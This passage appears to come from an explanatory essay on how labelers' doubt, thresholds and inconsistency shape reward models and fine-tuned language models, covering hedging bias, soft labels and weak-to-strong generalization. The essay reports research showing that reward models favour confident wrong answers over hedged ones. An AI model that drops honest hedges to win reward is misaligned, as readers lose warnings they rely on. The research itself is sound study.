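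Cecil and Freedman also show that a careful detector can seem to raise many false alarms. They had the language model GPT-5 search the same answers for errors. Only 2% of its alarms counted as correct when they were checked against just the passages on which all the human raters agreed. After medical experts reviewed the disputed passages, 90% counted as correct. The reviewers read GPT-5's comments and may have given them too much weight, but most of the increase probably came from errors that the first raters had overlooked.

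Expertise seems to matter more when the answer is less visible. *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods* suggests that crowds can do well when the text states something openly, but that experts may be needed when a reader has to infer it. Results from medical images fit this. In *CleanPatrick* (2025), medical crowdworkers and dermatologists agreed on 96% of images when checking for duplicates or off-topic images, but on only 67% when checking for wrong diagnoses. *Impact of Radiologist Experience on AI Annotation Quality in Chest Radiographs* found that less experienced staff could mark simple structures satisfactorily, but experience helped with complex ones.

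Experts also differ in their threshold for judging that something is wrong. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked the diagnoses attached to 240 chest X-rays and disagreed on 47 of them. In 40 of those cases, one accepted the diagnosis and the other either saw nothing wrong or couldn't make out the diagnosed condition. An imitator trained on one radiologist would probably flag disease noticeably more often than one trained on the other.

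### How labels lose doubt

A label can reflect caution without recording the uncertainty behind it. A well-known dataset uses a field guide to label mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and it labels species of unknown edibility "poisonous". A classifier trained on it will sensibly steer people away from those species. But *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* (2026) points out that the dataset does not record which species they were. The classifier therefore cannot learn to distinguish mushrooms known to be poisonous from those whose edibility is unknown.

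Suppose five people rate a post. Two consider it harmful, one considers it harmless and two are unsure. The rating form and the way the engineer processes the answers determine what the model receives.

| Treatment of the answers | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| The form forces a choice, and both unsure raters play safe | Four "harmful", one "harmless" |
| The engineer then keeps only the majority label | "Harmful" |
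| The engineer deletes "unsure" answers | Two "harmful", one "harmless" |
| The engineer deletes any post that someone was unsure about | Nothing |
| The engineer keeps every answer | 40% harmful, 20% harmless, 40% unsure |

Deleting unsure answers is common in safety research. For *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts judged whether a simulated counselor's replies were harmful in 100 dialogues. The researchers then compared an AI judge with the experts' consensus on only 86 of these, leaving out dialogues that an expert had marked "neutral". *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) similarly dropped six of 72 chatbot responses after physicians answered "cannot judge". Both comparisons therefore omit some of the hardest cases. Waseem's dataset has the same gap, because the experts could skip tweets they were not confident about,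 and the amateurs never saw the skipped ones.

*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, instead gave raters an "ambiguous" option. Agreement between people and an AI judge rose from 0.64 to 0.67 when the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe". The extra label showed that some disagreements were over borderline cases.

*Soft labels* preserve disagreement by training the model on the proportion of raters who chose each label, rather than on the majority label alone. If three of five raters mark a post as harmful, the model learns to give "harmful" a probability of 0.6, just as a car trained to imitate drivers learns how often they wait. Training on the majority label instead pushes the model toward certainty even though the raters disagreed. Training on all five answers separately has the same effect as training on the soft label.

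Soft labels, like the pooled driving data, don't distinguish hesitant people from confident people who disagree. Asking raters for probabilities can reveal the difference, but raters often misjudge their own certainty. In the blood-cell experiment, averaging the raw probabilities produced labels no more accurate than those from yes-or-no votes. The probabilities became more useful only after the researchers corrected each rater's answers.

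### Telling a random rater from an undecided one

Companies that train chatbots often ask people which of two answers is better. Reward models typically learn from these choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out along with a version that allows for raters of different reliability:

$$P_j(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda_j (r_A - r_B)}}$$

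Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards, or underlying quality, of the two answers, and $\lambda_j$ measures how consistently rater $j$ picks the better one. A rater with $\lambda_j = 0$ chooses at random, and the standard model sets $\lambda_j = 1$ for everyone.

The choices depend only on $\lambda_j$ multiplied by the difference in quality, so very different situations can produce the same data:

| Rater | $\lambda_j$ | $r_A - r_B$ | Chance of choosing A |
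|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random, though A is clearly better | 0 | 3 | 50% |
| Careful, but A and B are equally good | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Careless, and A is much better | 0.5 | 2 | 73% |
| Careful, and A is somewhat better | 1 | 1 | 73% |

If either of the first two raters judged such pairs ten times, the engineer would expect about five choices each way. The engineer should discard the random clicks but keep the careful rater's choices, because their even split shows that the two answers are equally good.

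The engineer can tell the careful rater from the random one by adding easy pairs. On a pair with a quality difference of 3, the careful rater picks the better answer 95% of the time, while the random rater picks it 50% of the time. A "tie" button also helps, because the careful rater can use it on close pairs. Statisticians have long extended the Bradley–Terry model so that ties are most likely when two rewards are close. Discarding the ties before training removes this information.

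Novices present a harder problem because a single $\lambda_j$ describes each person's reliability. Liu and colleagues note that someone may be reliable on some kinds of prompt but not others. A novice might judge tone well but guess about drug doses. A single reliability figure would give too little weight to her opinions on tone and too much to her guesses about doses.

Pairwise comparison also discards a rater's threshold for harm. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, so someone who considers both answers unacceptable produces the same data as someone who likes both, if they rank them the same way. A rater's caution can affect training only if it changes which answer she prefers, for instance if she picks a refusal over a risky instruction. To record her threshold, engineers need to ask a separate question, such as whether each answer is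 safe enough to show.

### Reward models penalize hedging

Hedging is a chatbot's most direct way to express doubt, and reward models tend to score it poorly. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had a public reward model score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain replies averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86.

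The researchers traced this to the comparisons used to train the reward model, most of which came from people. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and hedged texts were preferred 9% less often than plain ones. By the Bradley–Terry formula, however, the reward model's 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies corresponds to a 99.7% chance that the plain reply is preferred. The short test replies differ from the longer texts in the training data, but the reward model appears to have turned a slight human preference for plain texts into a near-certain one.

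The penalty on hedges matters because people act on them. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on an AI's answer nearly 90% of the time when the AI stated it plainly, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when the AI hedged. If a chatbot learns to drop hedges, readers lose a warning they would have heeded.

The raters may not have disliked hedging as such. If writers hedge more when they know less, people could have rejected the hedged texts because they were worse. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoid this problem by keeping the answer fixed and adding only the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They tested five reward models on questions from four benchmarks. An ideal reward model would rank the four possible replies like this:

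$$r(\text{right, direct}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, direct})$$

All five models reversed the last step, ranking a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. Hedging the correct answer also reduced their accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. A chatbot trained with such a model would get more reward for hiding doubt than for admitting it, even when its answer was wrong.

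Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining. They recorded the list of numbers, $h$, with which a reward model represents each reply internally just before scoring it. They averaged these lists for hedged replies and for direct ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction, $p$. They then removed that direction from every reply:

$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The term $p^{\top}h$ measures how strongly the reply points in the "hedged" direction. After the change, the models still scored direct answers higher on questions where they ranked the right answer first, and scored hedged answers higher on questions where they did not. So the reward models had some information about their own uncertainty, which their bias against hedging had hidden.

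### Removing inconsistent raters

A common way to clean up labels is to remove raters who contradict themselves, but this can change how cautious the labels are. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

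The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points lower than those of the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts and raised the average rating. Unreliable raters therefore made the labels in this dataset more permissive, and a system trained with their ratings included would have been less cautious.

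The pattern may be partly arithmetic, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. The result is also weak evidence about novices in particular, because the raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained almost none of the difference in consistency.

Inconsistent raters can also produce false alarms. In *Judge-dependent safety gains*, one physician called 87.8% of chatbot responses unsafe in one batch and 5.8% in another. The researchers threw out the first batch because the physician had given nearly identical explanations for 79 of the 90 responses. A model trained on that batch would have seemed extremely careful.

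A rater's inconsistent scores sometimes reflect real doubt rather than noise. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish people who have no opinion from people whose weak opinion depends on what comes to mind. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which suggests no opinion. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral reply about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could reasonably see that reply as either balanced or evasive. The greeting scores are safe to discard, but the second rater's scores reflect real doubt, which a soft label could preserve.

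### Experts only, weighted raters or separate labels

Hiring only experts makes the most sense when the right answer is hard to see and a mistake would be serious. In *Evaluating Interactive 2D Visualization as a Sample Selection Strategy* (2026), a study of biomedical recordings, models trained on all the experts' labels consistently outperformed models trained on all the non-experts' labels. But *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a survey of ways to measure agreement, warns that a uniform group of experts can agree strongly while amplifying their shared biases. Novices vary more, but training and feedback reduce that variation.

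Waseem proposes a cheaper approach, in which amateurs label everything and experts mainly review the items on which the amateurs disagree. This works if amateurs are usually right when they all agree, but they may not be when errors are hard to notice. In Cecil and Freedman's medical data, GPT-5 alone flagged 389 passages that people had accepted, and the reviewers confirmed most of the disputed errors overall. Experts should therefore also check a random sample of the items that nobody flagged.

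Weighting raters by their estimated reliability uses everyone's labels. The classic method, published by the statisticians Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimates each person's hit rate and false-alarm rate without needing the right answers:

1. Take the majority label of each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each rater's labels with these guesses to estimate how often she flags harmful items and how often she flags harmless ones.
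3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item is harmful.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

Suppose 20% of posts are harmful. Two alarm-prone raters each flag 95% of harmful posts and 40% of harmless ones, and a strict rater flags 60% and 5%. The two alarm-prone raters flag a post and the strict one clears it. If the raters err independently, the odds that the post is harmful are:

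$$\frac{0.20}{0.80} \times \frac{0.95}{0.40} \times \frac{0.95}{0.40} \times \frac{0.40}{0.95} = 0.59$$

The post has a 37% probability of being harmful, although most raters labeled it "harmful". The method gives less weight to the alarm-prone raters' flags and more weight to their clearances, since they clear only 5% of harmful posts. The engineer can then choose how cautious the system should be. If missing a harmful post is four times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag any post with a probability above 20%, including this one.

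Dawid and Skene's method fails when most raters share a mistake, because it treats their consensus as evidence of the truth. If nearly everyone misreads a dialect, the few who understand it will appear unreliable. A few items with trusted answers give the method a more reliable standard to compare raters against. In the crowdworker experiment by Epping and colleagues, most of the benefit of correcting the raters came from six images with trusted answers per person.

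Keeping each rater's labels separate is the most flexible choice. Liu and colleagues describe reward models that take information about a rater as input and predict that person's preferences. An engineer could use such a model to imitate raters with a low threshold on medical questions and a higher one on jokes. This approach requires many labels per person, and the model can learn a rater's careless habits as easily as her careful ones.

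The best choice also depends on why the raters are being consulted. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes raters who stand in for the designers, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have some authority to decide because they represent the public. Correcting a rater's threshold brings the labels closer to the truth when the question is whether a cell is cancerous. But if a representative group is asked how much risk a chatbot may take with its users, the threshold is what they are there to decide, so correcting it toward the experts' would overrule them.

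## When the model knows more than the people it imitates

A language model that learns from novices' answers has usually been trained on far more text than the novices have read. During pretraining, the first stage, it learns many facts and skills by predicting text. Fine-tuning then adjusts it with a much smaller set of examples, such as questions that novices have answered. A novice who writes "I am not sure" is describing a gap in her own knowledge, but the model often has different gaps.

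### Doubt in the wrong place

Suppose a model imitates a novice on 1,000 factual questions. She knows 500 of the answers and hedges on the rest. The model can reliably produce the right answer to 700, which is what "knowing" means here. If it hedges exactly where she did, the outcome depends on who knows what:

| | Model knows | Model does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Novice knows, so the model answers plainly | 400 questions: rightly plain | 100 questions: doubt is missing |
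| Novice does not know, so the model hedges | 300 questions: needless hedge | 200 questions: rightly hedged |

The copied hedges still carry some information, since the model lacks the answer to 40% of the questions it hedges on and 20% of those it answers plainly. But 300 of the 500 hedges are needless, so a reader who ignores every hedged answer loses 300 good ones. The 100 plain answers that should have been hedged are more dangerous, because the model has learned to sound confident on those questions without having the facts.

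Suppose the model instead imitates an expert who knows 900 answers, including 680 of the 700 that the model can give. She hedges on only 100 questions, and the model can answer just 20 of those. The other 80 are among the 300 questions that the model can't answer, but she answers the remaining 220 plainly. The novice hedges on 200 of those 300. In this example, the novice passes on more of the caution the model needs, along with a great deal that it doesn't.

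### Training on answers the model could not have known

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied the effect of fine-tuning a model on correct answers it doesn't already know. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, varying the worked examples in the prompt and sometimes sampling at random. If the model never gave the right answer, they classed the question as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown questions.

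The model learned the unknown answers slowly, and learning them damaged what it already knew. One copy trained only on questions the model couldn't answer. At its best point in training, it still got 95.6% right on a separate set of questions whose answers the model already knew well. By the time it had memorized its training answers, its score had fallen to 55.8%. A copy trained on questions the model could sometimes answer stayed above 97% throughout.

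Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a habit of giving answers it has no basis for. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) explains the same effect as forgetting, in which new facts disturb the storage of old ones. On either account, training on an expert's correct answers can make a model less reliable if it has to memorize them.

The researchers also tried replacing the answer to every unknown training question with "I don't know". This table shows the results at the best point in training, when half the training questions were unknown:

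| Training answers for unknown questions | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% |

The model's right answers fell by about 7 points and its wrong answers by about 35. This is caution in the full sense, since the model lost some reward while making far fewer errors. The model became cautious even though nobody demonstrated caution, because the researchers had tested the model itself to decide where to place the doubt.

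Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) show in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that the placement of "I don't know" answers in the training data is essential. They fine-tuned three copies of Llama 2 7B on quiz questions. The first received the true answer to every question. The second received "I don't know" for the questions the original model tended to get wrong. The third received just as many "I don't know" answers, but on randomly chosen questions.

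On new questions, the copy with well-placed doubt said "I don't know" more often as the questions became less familiar. The copy with random doubt had learned how often to say it overall, but said it at about the same rate whether or not it was likely to know the answer.

Kang and colleagues explain this as a kind of blind guess. The model can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions, so it reduces its loss by learning what sort of answer such questions usually get. It then gives the same sort of answer to new unfamiliar questions, either inventing a confident fact or answering "I don't know", depending on which was usual in training.

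Novices' doubt probably falls between the two kinds of label in this experiment. Obscure facts are hard for both people and models, so a novice's "I don't know" will match a gap in the model's knowledge more often than it would by chance. We don't know how much more often, because neither study trained a model on real novices' hedges.

A model can also learn to express doubt from penalties for mistakes, without a demonstrator. In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $2p - 3(1-p)$ on average, which is above zero only when $p$ exceeds 0.6. As questions became less familiar, the model increasingly declined to answer. When "I don't know" carried the same penalty as a wrong answer, it guessed instead.

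### Do models hedge where they are likely to be wrong?

By default, the models of 2025 mostly did not. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected people's ratings of how confident various hedged sentences sounded, and trained a small model to turn any such sentence into a score. They then calculated how often a right answer sounded more confident than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that the wording is no better than a coin flip at telling them apart. These are results on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions:

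| Model | Asked the question only | Also told to hedge when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

A single instruction helped some models a lot, so they must have had information about their own reliability that their ordinary wording left out. Reward models are biased against hedging, which may be one reason for the omission. But GPT-5 barely improved, so the instruction isn't a dependable fix.

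Tao and colleagues also used fine-tuning to change where a model expresses doubt. They asked a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 200 questions ten times each and measured how much its answers to each question differed in meaning. For training, they paired each question with a sentence that expressed more doubt the more the answers differed. Other language models wrote the sentences, but Qwen's own inconsistency determined how much doubt each one expressed. The score rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on one set of questions, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA.

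An engineer could treat novices' hedges in the same way, keeping their natural wording but using the model's own test results to decide where each hedge belongs.

Models can express too much doubt as well as too little. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 versions of openly available models in seven languages. On questions with four options, a model's wording or stated percentage sometimes implied less than 25% confidence, even though a blind guess is right 25% of the time.

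The models' internal probabilities for the four options were a better guide to their accuracy than their words were, but asking for a hedged answer seemed to make even those probabilities less reliable. The average gap between internal confidence and accuracy was 0.11 with an ordinary prompt and 0.28 when the model also had to express its doubt. Terranova and colleagues conclude that models cannot faithfully put their uncertainty into words. They tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the largest current systems may do better.

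### Strong students of weak supervisors

If a model already knows more than its supervisor, the supervisor's labels might only need to show it which task to do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI with small models in the role of the less able human:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples, and fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
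3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

They report the share of the gap that the student closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model from step 3. With a supervisor at 60%, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

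| Task | Gap recovered by plain imitation |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

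The clean-up effect works only when mistakes are inconsistent, but a student here can correct even a supervisor's consistent mistake if the student learned the right answer in pretraining. Students gained least on preference prediction, the task closest to training on human raters.

The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must also have copied some errors. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. A large model has read a great deal of human writing, including human mistakes, so a person's errors may be much easier for it to imitate than a small model's.

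To discourage copying, they added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) writes the combined loss as:

$$L = (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y_w) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x), \hat f(x))$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probabilities on example $x$, $y_w$ is the supervisor's label, and $\hat f(x)$ is the answer the student currently favors, treated as if it were certain. CE is cross-entropy, the log-likelihood loss extended to labels that are probabilities. The weight $\gamma$ starts at zero and grows during training. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the extra term raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

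The formula also shows what happens to a supervisor's doubt. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the two terms together pull the student toward a weighted average of the supervisor's label and its own verdict. Suppose the task is to spot harmful posts and $\gamma$ is 0.5:

| Supervisor's probability of "harmful" | Answer the student favors | Probability of "harmful" it is trained toward |
|---|---|---|
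| 60% | Harmful | 80% |
| 60% | Harmless | 30% |
| 50% | Harmful | 75% |
| 50% | Harmless | 25% |
| 95% | Harmless | 47.5% |

When the supervisor is unsure, the student becomes fairly sure, one way or the other. The student is left unsure mainly when a confident supervisor contradicts it. The student's confidence is useful if the supervisor was unsure only because she lacked knowledge that the student has. It does harm if the post really was ambiguous, or if her 60% reflected a low threshold that the engineer wanted to keep.

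Burns and colleagues found that the extra term reduced the model's agreement with its supervisor mainly where the supervisor was wrong, but they measured only accuracy. An overcautious label counts as a mistake on that measure, so the method would probably remove deliberate caution too, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The extra term slightly hurt the smaller students in the original experiments. It helped only slightly in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), which gave it a weight of 0.2 and used the much smaller GPT-2 models to judge whether answers were harmless.

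### How the student's calibration depends on the supervisor's

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated forecaster is right on 70% of the occasions when she says she is 70% sure. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student that imitates its supervisor closely cannot be much better or worse calibrated than the supervisor. For yes-or-no questions, their result becomes:

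$$|C_{\text{student}} - C_{\text{supervisor}}| \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-d}}$$

$C$ is the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The disagreement $d$ is the average KL divergence between the supervisor's probabilities and the student's. Suppose a supervisor's confidence is off by 20 percentage points on average. If $d$ is 0.01, the student's confidence is off by between 10 and 30 points on average. If $d$ is 0.1, the range widens to between 0 and 51 points, so the bound is informative only when the student imitates the supervisor closely.

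A student model can avoid its supervisor's errors only if it is allowed to disagree with the supervisor, but then there is no guarantee that it will be as well calibrated as the supervisor. In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, larger students tended to be worse calibrated. As supervisor size increased, the student's calibration error fell and then rose.

A model that closely imitates novices who underrate themselves would be underconfident too. If the novices are right 80% of the time when they say they are 60% sure, a model that reproduces their probabilities exactly would be as well. It would sound modest, but sounding equally modest about every answer wouldn't help readers decide which ones to check.

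### Which errors the student inherits

Student models seem to learn most from supervisors whose strengths differ from their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The students improved more on tasks where their predictions had overlapped less with the supervisor's.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derived exactly what gets through for a simple kind of student. Their formula splits the supervisor's error, $e$, into a part that the student can represent, $Pe$, and a part that it can't, $Qe$:

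$$\text{supervisor's risk} = \lVert Pe\rVert^2 + \lVert Qe\rVert^2, \qquad \text{student's risk} = A + \lVert Pe\rVert^2$$

Risk here means average squared error, and $A$ is the risk the student would have with perfect labels. The student inherits all of $Pe$ and filters out all of $Qe$. With several supervisors, $e$ is the weighted average of their errors.

Their two-dimensional example shows that the supervisors' accuracy alone can't tell us whether the student will do better or worse than they do. The supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's risk is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The formula gives these numbers if $A$ is 2 and the supervisors' error has a part of size 4 in one direction and a part of size 1 in the other. The student's risk is then $2 + 1 = 3$ if it can represent only the small part, and $2 + 4 = 6$ if it can represent only the large part.

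Li and Cai do not discuss caution, so applying their result to it is an inference. The formula counts any departure from the correct answer as error, whether careless or cautious. Suppose the correct answer is how long a skilled driver would wait at a junction. A learner driver waits two seconds too long in the dark, goes too soon in front of motorcycles, and waits longer than usual when she is tired. A student model with a camera can represent darkness and motorcycles but not her tiredness, so it would copy the extra wait in the dark and the mistake with motorcycles, and filter out the effect of tiredness.

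Whether the student copies a pattern depends on whether it can represent that pattern, not on whether the pattern is a precaution or a blunder. This agrees with the earlier conclusion that cloning copies restraint best when the cause of that restraint is visible.

The proof assumes squared error and a student whose predictions are linear in its labels, such as a single final layer trained on top of a frozen network. It doesn't cover fine-tuning a whole language model. Li and Cai also prove that, without further assumptions, even unlimited unlabeled examples aren't enough to determine which supervisor the student should rely on more. Determining this requires some correct labels, though possibly not many.

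### Learning an attitude to risk from choices

A student might filter out a supervisor's particular habits and still pick up a general attitude to risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) describes such an attitude as a stable disposition that determines how someone acts on a given perception of danger. It is separate from beliefs about how dangerous something is, so two people who agree that a bet has a 50% chance of winning can still differ on whether to take it.

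Betley and colleagues (2025) found that language models can pick up such an attitude from examples that don't mention it. Models fine-tuned on risk-seeking or risk-averse choices later described themselves that way, even though the training examples contained no self-descriptions.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk-seeking half with Gemma 2 9B. They trained it to make risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller guaranteed one. When they asked the model questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety, all its answers matched its training.

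A very small change to the model, adding one fixed list of numbers to its internal activity for every question, produced the same self-descriptions. This suggests that the model had learned a general tendency toward risk rather than memorizing individual bets. But a model that calls itself bold may not act boldly elsewhere, and Bozoukov and colleagues didn't train a risk-averse version.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested choices directly. They wanted agents with a specific degree of caution about money and other resources, given by the utility function:

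$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

Here $x$ is an amount in dollars. Under this function, a coin flip for \$100 or nothing is worth as much as a certain \$38, although its average payout is \$50. The ideal agent therefore takes a certain \$40 over the coin flip. It still accepts some risks, such as preferring a 75% chance of \$600 to a certain \$5.

The study compared two ways to teach this. Some models trained on example choices, such as 1,000 worked answers. Others learned from a written description of a risk-averse character. For these, a copy of the model with the description in its prompt guided the training of a copy without it, and the practice questions never used the test's format.

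The researchers then changed the form of the test, for example by replacing percentages with words such as "likely". The models trained on examples had apparently learned to answer only one kind of question. For two Qwen models, the best versions trained on a description chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, while those trained on examples did so 46% to 57% of the time. When the models had to divide up a budget themselves instead of choosing from a list, those trained on examples often put everything on the gamble.

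The advantage did not extend to two Gemma models, for which training on examples worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model trained on a description was too cautious whenever a gamble was close to the borderline. In all four models, this training increased the preference for immediate rewards. So a model can learn an attitude to risk from choices alone, but how far the attitude spreads varies by model and is hard to predict.

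Researchers have also trained models on real people's gambles. *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (2023) fitted a predictor to more than a million choices by 14,711 people, using a language model's internal representation of each gamble as the input. *Centaur* (2024) presents a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on Psych-101, a large collection of choices from psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts some people's decisions well, but questions whether this shows that it works the way human thinking does.

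Models trained on human choices can predict much of how people gamble. According to *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024), one such neural network explained 73.8% of the variation across a large set of gambles, while prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of such choices, explained 45.6%. These studies measured how well the models predict gambles, so they don't show whether a model trained this way becomes more careful at anything else.

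Gambling data differ from novices' behavior in three ways that make an attitude to risk easier to learn. The fine-tuning examples follow one rule throughout, whereas novices are inconsistent. Choosing a bet takes no physical skill, so a refusal can't be due to slow reactions. The odds are usually stated in the question, so everyone is judging the same risk.

The last difference may matter most. Suppose two learner drivers refuse the same six-second gap in traffic. One thinks the chance of a crash is 1% and would accept up to 0.5%. The other thinks it is 0.1% and would accept up to 0.05%. Their refusals look identical in the data, although the second driver is ten times as cautious. Now suppose the real chance is 0.1% and a car estimates it correctly. The car should go if it adopts the first driver's limit and wait if it adopts the second's. To learn which limit to copy, the engineer would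 have to ask the drivers how dangerous they thought the gap was.
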